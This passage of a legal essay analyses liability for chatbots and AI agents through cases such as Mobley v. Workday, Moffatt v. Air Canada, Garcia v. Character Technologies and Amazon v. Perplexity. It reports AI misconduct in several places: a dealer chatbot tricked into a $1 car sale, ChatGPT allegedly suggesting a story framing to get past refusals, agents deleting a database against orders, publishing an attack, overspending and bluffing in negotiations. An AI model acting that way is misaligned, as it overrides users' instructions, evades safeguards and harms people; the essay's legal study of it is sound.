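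On September 14, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions for the race, sex, age and disability claims. These would include everyone affected unless they opted out. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

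That comparison is weaker than it sounds. By the plaintiffs' own figures, there were more than 27 million job offers in 2024, about one for every 13 applications, so most people would get a rejection or silence from either kind of employer, and a difference would show up only in the rates. Those odds also weaken the plaintiffs' stories. A run of 100 failures would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 tries, but so many people apply through Workday that thousands could have such a run. Lin found Mobley's record enough to make his allegations plausible, a much lower standard than proof.

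Workday's more serious point is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. Unless the plaintiffs can measure the disparity, they will struggle even if Lin reads "agent" broadly. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group suing over age, its members will have to sue one at a time, and few people will pay a lawyer over a job they might not have got anyway.

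### Air Canada's chatbot

Mobley v. Workday is a case against the company that made the software, whereas Moffatt v. Air Canada was against a company that used software to deal with its customers.

In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about C$1,640 and applied in time. Air Canada refused the claim because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with that policy. An employee later admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

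Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims of up to C$5,000, usually without lawyers. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The first quotation is Rivers's paraphrase, though people often attribute it to the airline.

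Rivers answered on February 14, 2024, that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link. Rivers saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. He did not hold that the airline had made a contract on the chatbot's terms. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it had offered no evidence that it had taken any. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

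The decision has very little weight as precedent, since it binds no court and does not bind the tribunal in later cases. Air Canada made a weak case and told Rivers nothing about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot probably wasn't a large language model, since the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A better-prepared defendant might have relied more on the link in the chatbot's answer. The core of the ruling is still persuasive because it needs no new law. A company is responsible for a wrong policy it prints in a leaflet, and the ruling applies the same principle to a chatbot.

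### Actual and apparent authority

American agency law leads to the same result. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Companies count as persons under this definition, but software doesn't, and the restatement's commentary calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". So Workday can be an employer's agent, but its program cannot. By the same reasoning, Air Canada's chatbot was a tool the airline used to speak to customers, not its agent. Some scholars would nevertheless treat an AI agent much like an employee.

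An agent can commit its principal to a deal in two main ways. The first is actual authority, which the agent has when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told it, that the principal wants it to act. Say a landlord tells her building manager to hire plumbers for jobs costing up to $500. If he books a $300 repair, she has to pay for it.

Apparent authority depends on what the outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did. Suppose the landlord privately cuts the manager's limit to $100 but doesn't tell the plumber, whose $300 bills she has paid for years. The manager books another $300 repair. He no longer has actual authority to do this, but the landlord still owes the plumber the money, because her conduct led the plumber to believe that the manager could order the work. The landlord may recover her loss from the manager, who broke her instructions.

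If the landlord replaces the manager with an AI agent, she should owe the plumber the same $300, but she can't recover it from the software. She can only seek it from the seller, under a contract that may well exclude such losses. The plumber's claim is straightforward because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. A federal appeals court took a similar view in State Farm v. Bockhorst (1972), when it held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. The court reasoned that a computer only follows the directions people give it.

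The choice between "tool" and "agent" matters more when the software does something extreme, such as ordering a $9,000 replumbing from a plumber the landlord has never dealt with. A human manager might have neither actual nor apparent authority to do that, so the landlord would owe nothing. If the software is her tool, the order is hers, as if she had mistyped a number, and she has to rely on the law of mistake. That law generally lets her cancel the contract if the plumber knew, or had reason to know, that something had gone wrong. Either way, the outcome depends largely on what the plumber could reasonably believe.

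The same question settles most cases in which a user tricks a chatbot. In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with anything he said, then offered $1 for a new Tahoe. The chatbot agreed. The dealer did not hand over the car, and nobody sued. The visitor would almost certainly have lost a lawsuit because he knew the dealer had not agreed to the sale. Moffatt, by contrast, had asked an ordinary question and received a believable answer.

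Cases are harder when software acts on both sides, because no person held any belief about the deal when it was made. In Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades in which B2C2's program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after Quoine's trading platform malfunctioned. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the court held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had known of the mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew, because the program could do only what he had written it to do. Nobody writes a language model's decisions in advance, so a court would have to consider what other people knew, perhaps the deployer's staff who could have read the logs.

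## Garcia v. Character Technologies and Amazon v. Perplexity: the first suits over chatbots and agents

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked to chatbots for more than ten months before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the chatbots, and her case led to an early and detailed American ruling on how tort law applies to a language model. In August 2026, Amazon v. Perplexity, a dispute over a shopping agent, produced the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and hacking law.

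### The order in Garcia

Character Technologies offers an app, Character A.I., in which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from Game of Thrones, and some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone, but he found it five days later and messaged one of the characters moments before his death.

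In an order filed on May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead after the defendants moved to dismiss it. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact.

The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Florida normally imposes that duty only on someone with custody of the person, such as a hospital, and Garcia conceded that no defendant had custody. Conway relied instead on a 1992 case about a digging machine that hit a buried power cable. Under the broader rule in that case, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. In her view, releasing the app to the public created such a risk. The Alassaf family had identified no comparable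 duty in Taamneh, but they were suing over an attack by someone else.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Accepting that argument would have ended the strict liability claims. Florida's Supreme Court follows an older restatement of tort law that lists examples of products, such as cars, water heaters and chairs, but does not define the word. Courts have generally refused to treat words, images and ideas as products. In 2002, for example, a federal judge in Connecticut rejected a mother's product liability claim over a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son.

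Conway preferred a Florida trial judge's reasoning in Brookes v. Lyft (2022). A person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver, and the judge treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked rather than any idea it expressed. Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. Garcia's objections to the sexual conversations and to what the characters wrote about suicide were about content. Garcia also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and used characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from this second group of defects.

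Her explanation was that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning is too broad, since every conversation in an app is possible only because of how somebody built it. The distinction works well for age checks, which a company can add without deciding what a chatbot may say, but badly for the human mannerisms. Garcia alleged that the characters stuttered, typed "Uhm" and insisted that they were real people. All of these are words, and the company would change them the same way it would change what the model writes about suicide, by retraining or instructing the model.

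The judges in the social media cases could separate Meta's features from posts that other people wrote. A language model's designer is responsible for the features and, to a large extent, the words, so the line between design and content is harder to draw. Courts also have less reason to draw it, except where the First Amendment requires it.

Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* stresses that the Garcia holding covers only defects in the app's design. Other courts have disagreed about whether similar software is a product. In 2023, a California state judge wrote that Facebook was more like a service, while the federal judge in the Oakland social media cases asked whether each feature resembled a tangible good. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* cites Garcia as one sign that courts are becoming more willing to apply strict liability.

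The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Its preamble says that information as such is not a product, so European courts may still have to separate a chatbot's design from its words.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller once did for male customers under 21. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games and to people on social media without explaining how they were alike.

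The judge in Garcia thought that speech has to express something, and drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in Moody. Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE called this analysis "cursory" and said that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some force because Barrett was discussing a platform's own right to choose what it shows, whereas Character Technologies relied on readers' rights. A story can move or inform a reader even if no human chose its words.

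Even so, a ruling that the output was speech would not necessarily have ended the case. If a man posed as a therapist and had sexual conversations with a depressed child for months, the child's parents could probably sue him, even though his words were speech. The claim about age checks does not depend on the chatbot's words.

### Google as a supplier

Google said it had not made or distributed the app. Conway kept Google in the case on two theories, both of which matter to any developer whose model other companies build into their products.

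The first treats Google as the maker of a component. In Florida, a component maker is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A supplier does not meet the second test just by working with its customer. Conway cited a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court held that this was not substantial participation. Google also would not have met the test just because Character Technologies used techniques that Google had made public, like those behind LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot model. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that the model was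 "initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services.

The flooded shop shows how the two routes differ. If the model tends to treat anyone who stops replying as gone, whatever product it is in, the shopkeeper can argue that the component was defective. If the model is sound and the property-software company connected it to the heating controls without a confirmation step, the developer is liable only if it took a substantial part in making that connection. The rule spares suppliers of sound components from having to inspect everything their customers build. The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a valve, because no one can list in advance every way the model will behave, which makes it difficult to say when it is sound.

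Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, and that Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Conway thought it plausible to infer that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. On whether Google had given substantial help, she distinguished Taamneh because Twitter had offered everyone the same service, while Google had fitted its services to one customer's needs.

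The inference about Google's knowledge is weak. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that at this stage the judge could not consider anything Google did to correct the problem after 2021. Knowing that one model carries a risk is also different from knowing that another company's later app is defective. Conway's point about tailored services would look weaker if courts extended Cox beyond copyright, because the question in Cox was whether a service was tailored to the infringement, not to the customer. The component theory is the safer basis for suing a developer because it does not depend on what the developer knew.

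### Settlement

A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before any jury heard her case (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described the agreement as "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

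The Eleventh Circuit therefore never reviewed Conway's order, which does not bind other judges. Judges who cite it will be relying only on its reasoning, which is stronger on whether the app is a product than on whether its output is speech or on what Google knew.

### OpenAI's misuse defence

Parents came up only once in the Garcia order, in response to the defendants' argument that the failure-to-warn claim should fail because Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's use of technology or usually read warnings. Conway knew of no rule that plaintiffs must show a history of heeding warnings. It was enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers.

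OpenAI has blamed the user much more directly. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, claiming defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam to hide his plans from them and given him harmful information, and that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without ever ending a conversation.

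In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's misuse. Its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI said that Adam had broken these rules, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. It also said he had told ChatGPT that people close to him had ignored his appeals for help.

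Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in just the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave. Adam had got past some refusals by saying he was writing a story, a tactic his parents alleged ChatGPT had suggested.

California's misuse defence covers only unforeseeable misuse, and OpenAI could hardly argue that it couldn't have foreseen a 16-year-old using ChatGPT, or some users being suicidal. Its terms of service also help it less than on-screen messages helped Tesla, because few people read such terms. The 100 referrals are stronger evidence for OpenAI, but like George McGee's 23 strikeouts, they also gave the company a record of its safeguard not working.

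OpenAI's better argument is about causation, since courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal chain, except when the defendant had caused the person's mental state. If a jury rejects that argument, it could still reduce OpenAI's percentage of fault because of Adam's history or any carelessness by his parents.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, several of them about adults. An age check would not have protected Zane Shamblin, who was 23 when he died, and a jury is likely to hold an adult more responsible for his own choices than it would a child.

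The case of Suzanne Adams is closer to Benavides. Her son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, and her estate claims that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions that she was plotting against him. Any fault a jury assigned to the son would not count as hers. But California keeps joint and several liability only for economic losses, so OpenAI could still benefit from blaming him.

State attorneys general also sued OpenAI in 2026. When a state sues a company for misleading the public, as New Mexico did with Meta, the company can't blame the state for misusing the product, and the penalty can depend on the number of violations rather than on how fault is divided.

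### A shopping agent without the store's permission

Amazon v. Perplexity is about software that acts, whereas in the chatbot suits the harm came through conversation. Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine, makes a browser called Comet. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can find and buy things on Amazon for a logged-in user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a program to a website, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

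Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a broader California law. The federal act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and obtains information from it, and a company can sue if it loses at least $5,000 in a year. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

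The dispute was partly over whose permission counted, since the shoppers had agreed to the visits and Amazon had not. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) calls this a central question in the case. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Search Engine Journal). She barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of the store and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected.

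Chesney relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling against a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The judges imagined a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank bans him, his friend's permission is no longer enough to let him in.

The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order the next week, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" (Stockopedia).

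### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On August 4, Judge Milan Smith, writing for all three judges, threw out the injunction. He relied on how the Assistant works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, and the law firm WSGR both describe in detail:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
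3. The servers send back directions for navigating the page.
4. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser.

Perplexity's own servers never contact Amazon's. The panel concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the intruder because the statute punishes people, and "however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The California claim failed for the same reason, since that statute also applies to the person who causes the access.

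The judges added that the federal act is also a criminal statute, so they should resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent.

The panel did not rule that a shopper's permission overrides a store's, and did not need to, because a company that has not entered a site does not need permission from either. This is a sensible reading of a statute about getting into computers. A company that helps a user get into a site without entering it may still share the blame for what happens next.

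However, the distinction has odd results for agents. Perplexity's servers decided how the Assistant should move through the store, but the case depended on where the browser ran. If an agent's browser runs in its developer's data centre, the developer's systems contact the store directly, so a court might treat the developer as the intruder, even though the shopper would notice no difference. WSGR therefore advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use.

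Smith wrote that the panel was neither creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" nor deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's post, thought courts would now look closely at what each provider does to help its users, and that at some undefined point the provider would become the legally relevant actor. He mentioned Ticketmaster's successful 2007 suit against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce tickets. He expected inconsistent rulings and high defence costs.

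### Amazon turns to contract law

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents' visits (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

In a footnote to the August opinion, the judges wrote that the outcome does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Because the judges limited the August ruling to the record before them, it would lose its factual basis if Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers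 did contact Amazon's.

Amazon has also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and telling Muse users that unauthorised agents violate the store's conditions. Amazon compared Muse to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see people's passwords.

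Contract law can protect a website. LinkedIn failed in the Ninth Circuit to use the hacking statute to stop hiQ from copying public profiles, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, according to Ropes & Gray. Amazon would have a harder time making a contract claim if Perplexity never accepted its terms. The shoppers did, but Amazon would gain little by suing its own customers over a few purchases. It might instead argue that Perplexity induced them to break their contracts.

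Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's belongings, in this case servers. But in Intel v. Hamidi (2003), California's Supreme Court required some harm to the computers or their operation, and an agent making a purchase puts about as much load on a server as a person does.

### Losses an agent causes by itself

Amazon's hacking claims concerned the Assistant's access to the store, not any mistake it made there. No court appears to have decided a case about a loss caused by an autonomous agent's own action, such as deleting data, paying the wrong person or breaking into a system. The Ninth Circuit panel found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what agents do.

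One reason is that the first victims have mostly been customers. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised and offered a refund, and Lemkin restored the data. If he had sued, he would first have had to deal with Replit's terms of service, and software companies' terms usually limit what a customer can recover.

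Tort law might not have helped him either. Most states apply some form of the economic loss rule, under which a customer whose only loss is financial generally has to rely on the contract. Courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The shopkeeper whose stock was ruined by the burst pipes signed no contract with the companies and lost physical goods, so neither obstacle would apply.

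## Which of these rules would carry over to AI agents

Without a ruling on a loss that an agent caused by itself, lawyers have to reason from the earlier cases. Those cases depended largely on who controlled the system at the time, who could foresee the harm and who got hurt. The table compares the cases as of December 2026.

| Case | Who was in control | Who could foresee the harm | Who got hurt | Who paid |
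|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taamneh | Platforms ran the feeds, ISIS planned the attack | Platforms, in general terms only | Bystander | Nobody |
| Anderson | TikTok | TikTok, the mother alleges | User, a child | Undecided |
| K.G.M. | Meta and Google | Both companies, the jury found | User, a child | Meta 70%, Google 30%, on appeal |
| Hsu | Driver supervising Autopilot | Driver, from the warnings | Driver | Nobody |
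| Benavides | Driver supervising Autopilot | Driver, and Tesla after a 2017 recommendation | Bystanders | Tesla 33% of compensation plus punitive damages, on appeal; driver settled |
| Mobley | Workday's software and the employers | Disputed | Job applicants | Undecided |
| Moffatt | Air Canada | Air Canada | Customer | Air Canada |
| Garcia | Character Technologies | The company and Google, the mother alleged | User, a child | Defendants settled |
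| Amazon v. Perplexity | Shopper using Perplexity's agent | Perplexity, which Amazon had told to stay out | Amazon | Nobody so far |

Companies have mostly lost or settled when no one was responsible for supervising the system that caused the harm. Tesla won when the driver who was supposed to prevent the harm was also the victim, and shared the blame when the driver's failure hurt strangers. These are only a few cases, two of the verdicts are on appeal, and the Hsu and Benavides juries sat in different states and heard different evidence. Still, the pattern is unfavorable to companies that build agents, because agents often run unsupervised and can easily hurt strangers.

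The foresight requirement is harder to carry over to agents. A developer knows that agents sometimes overstep their instructions but usually can't predict which step will go wrong. Some scholars answer that it is enough to foresee that general kind of failure, and courts already apply a similar rule to drivers, who can be at fault without foreseeing the exact crash. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, agrees that general foresight can establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't show how to divide the blame between a developer and a user who could both foresee that kind of failure.

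### Limits, warnings and shares of fault

The best candidate to carry over is the idea behind geofencing in Benavides, that a maker should keep its product out of situations it can't handle if it can do so cheaply. An agent's permissions can set these limits. The software company in the flooded-shop example could let its building-management agent lower a thermostat and book repairs under $500, but require a human's approval to shut off the heat in January. Yao notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can already require approval for some commands and network connections, so a plaintiff could use them as evidence that such limits are feasible, much as General Motors' Super Cruise served as evidence against Tesla.

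The idea doesn't work when the danger comes from how an agent uses a permitted tool. A map can show which roads have cross traffic, but there is no comparable way to list which blog posts would be defamatory. In February 2026, the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly allowed it to blog and had not reviewed the post.

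Yao would require confirmation before any action that is irreversible, affects a third party, commits significant money or has legal consequences. This rule would have covered the blog post, but it would also cover nearly every email, because emails affect third parties. Yao concedes that users may get used to clicking "yes", as drivers get used to a car that rarely makes a mistake. Courts would do better to require confirmation only for a short list of drastic actions.

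Warnings carry over less well because they reach the user but not the shopkeeper downstairs. They can still affect how much blame a user deserves. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who filed a brief citing cases invented by ChatGPT and kept defending it after their opponents questioned it. Lawyers can easily check whether a case exists, but a landlord can't check how a language model will interpret a tenant's silence.

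Herbosch (2025), in the Lawfare article *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, states the general principle that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make informed decisions about using a system. Herbosch also accepts that developers of complex systems may be unable to explain the risks adequately. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" has the same weakness as Tesla's reminder to keep hands on the wheel, which did not tell drivers what might happen if they ignored it.

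Comparative fault carries over most easily, because juries already divide blame among companies and people who made different mistakes. It requires good evidence, and an agent's log can be better evidence than a car's because it can record the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals. Yao would treat missing or selective logs as evidence against the company that controlled them. The dispute over Tesla's crash data suggests that courts will need such a rule.

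Even with a complete log, it may be unclear whether more care would have prevented the harm. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which a court multiplies the loss by the probability that the carelessness caused it. If better testing would have had a 40% chance of preventing a $1 million flood, the developer would owe $400,000. Under the ordinary rule, it would owe nothing at 40% and the full amount at 60%.

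The rule might work better for software than for medicine. If the developer has kept that version of the model, an expert can run an agent through the same situation a thousand times with and without the safeguard, whereas a doctor can't go back and treat a patient differently under the same conditions.

But comparative fault divides a loss only among parties who did something wrong. If the developer, the deployer and the user all took reasonable care and the agent still floods the shop, the shopkeeper cannot recover damages for negligence and has to show that the product was defective.

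### Rules that depend on another wrongdoer or another speaker

An AI agent can't agree to work for anyone. It also has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it can't commit a wrong for which someone else could be vicariously liable. According to Solicitors Journal, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, issued a non-binding statement on English law in July 2026. It found vicarious liability hard to apply directly to AI systems, though an employer can still be liable when a human employee uses AI carelessly.

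Contract law avoids the problem because the electronic-transactions statutes treat an agent's actions as its deployer's, as the legal blogger profhoffman (2026) explains. Tort law has no such statute. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and several co-authors have proposed imposing legal duties on agents without necessarily making them legal persons, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. If legislatures did that, an agent could breach a duty, and courts could attribute the breach to the company behind it.

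Aiding and abetting also requires a wrongdoer, so it can't apply when an agent causes harm that no person intended. It could apply when someone uses an agent to commit a crime, such as a fraudster who has an agent write to pensioners and collect their bank details. That agent does much of the fraudster's work, like the burglar's bookkeeper in Halberstam, whereas the platforms in Taamneh had only carried ISIS's posts.

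The legal test is what the developer knew, not what its model processed. The developer would be in the position of a warned provider only if it had itself learned of the problem, for example because its monitoring had flagged the account.

Section 230 would seldom protect defendants from liability for an agent's actions, as the flooded shop illustrates. In *The Phantom Agent*, a Stanford white paper, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that recent cases are weakening the statute more generally. They rely on Anderson and Garcia, but the company in Garcia had not raised the statute in its motion to dismiss. The statute's definition of a content provider better supports their view that developers are responsible for what their models generate.

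### Does a freer agent leave its user with more of the blame?

The main academic proposals disagree about what should happen to a user who gives an agent a broad goal and leaves the rest to it.

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, start from how the law treats intent. Courts have never been able to look inside a mind, so they infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court can treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and then hold a person or company responsible for it. They call the AI system a "phantom agent" because its actions have legal effects though it can't bear responsibility. Five factors would guide the court:

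- Autonomy and initiative: how far the agent's behaviour went beyond what a human directed.
- Goal persistence: whether it kept adapting to obstacles in pursuit of an objective.
- Inducement of reliance: whether its design encouraged people to trust it or become attached to it.
- Opacity: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
- Deployment context: whether it worked in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people.

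Gervais and Nay also reported two experiments. In one, agents faced a series of failures that blocked their task, and none drifted from its objective in 50 trials. In the other, agents negotiated contracts in 100 sessions and routinely bluffed, for instance by inventing budget limits that were not in their instructions. A company that knows of such results would struggle to argue that an agent's bluffing was unforeseeable. But the tests were narrow, and an AI coding agent designed them, ran them and did the initial evaluation of the results with little human steering.

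Gervais and Nay seem to have a sufficient answer to the objection that this treats the agent as a person in all but name. They say that responsibility always ends up with a human or a company and that the agent gains no rights. A more practical objection is that the five factors help a judge decide when to treat conduct as intentional, but not how to divide the damages. On that, the paper offers little more than the principle that developers, deployers, integrators and users should each be responsible for what they shaped. A plaintiff may not even want a finding of intent, because liability insurance usually excludes harm that the insured intended.

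Gervais and Nay compare a user who delegates broadly to an employer, who bears more risk the more discretion an employee has. On this view, a landlord who tells an agent to "run the building" takes on more risk than one who tells it to lower the heating at night.

Yao reaches nearly the opposite result by sorting each harmful step into one of three types of interaction:

- Pure tool use, in which the user controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply.
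- Collaborative planning, in which the human and the system share the work. In one version, the human sets a goal and the agent chooses the means. In the other, the system gives advice and the human carries it out, as the lawyers in Mata did.
- Autonomous drift, in which the agent replaces the user's goal with one that nobody gave it. Yao puts the alleged conversations in Garcia here.

The type depends on four facts from the log: whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without asking.

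Yao's main example of an agent choosing how to pursue a user's goal comes from a March 2026 New York Times report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that, and ended up spending nearly €4,000 to attend.

Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the goal but not the method. A person who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so liability should fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without spending limits. If a user knowingly gives an agent blanket authority to sign contracts, a court could assign the user part of the blame.

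Yao applies the old distinction between a detour and a frolic to autonomous drift. A delivery driver who stops for coffee on his route is on a detour, and his employer is still liable if he hits someone. If he drives to another city to see a friend, he is on a frolic, and the employer isn't liable. Yao would likewise free the user of a drifting agent from vicarious liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

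The contractor comparison is incomplete because a victim can sue a contractor but not an agent. Yao would make the developer or deployer pay instead, but that is a new rule that doesn't follow from the old one. The frolic comparison is weaker still, because an employee on a frolic is pursuing his own affairs, and the law doesn't recognise an agent as having any. A landlord who saw in the log that her agent was misbehaving and did nothing should also remain liable for her own carelessness, whatever the agent was doing.

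The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different claims. Gervais and Nay mainly ask whether an outsider who dealt with the agent can collect from the person who sent it. Yao's examples focus more on whether that person can blame the company that built the agent. The Davos organisers might have had a claim against Heyneman if they reasonably believed that his agent could commit him, and he might then have had a claim against the agent's maker. If the maker's terms of service barred his claim, he could have to bear the loss himself.

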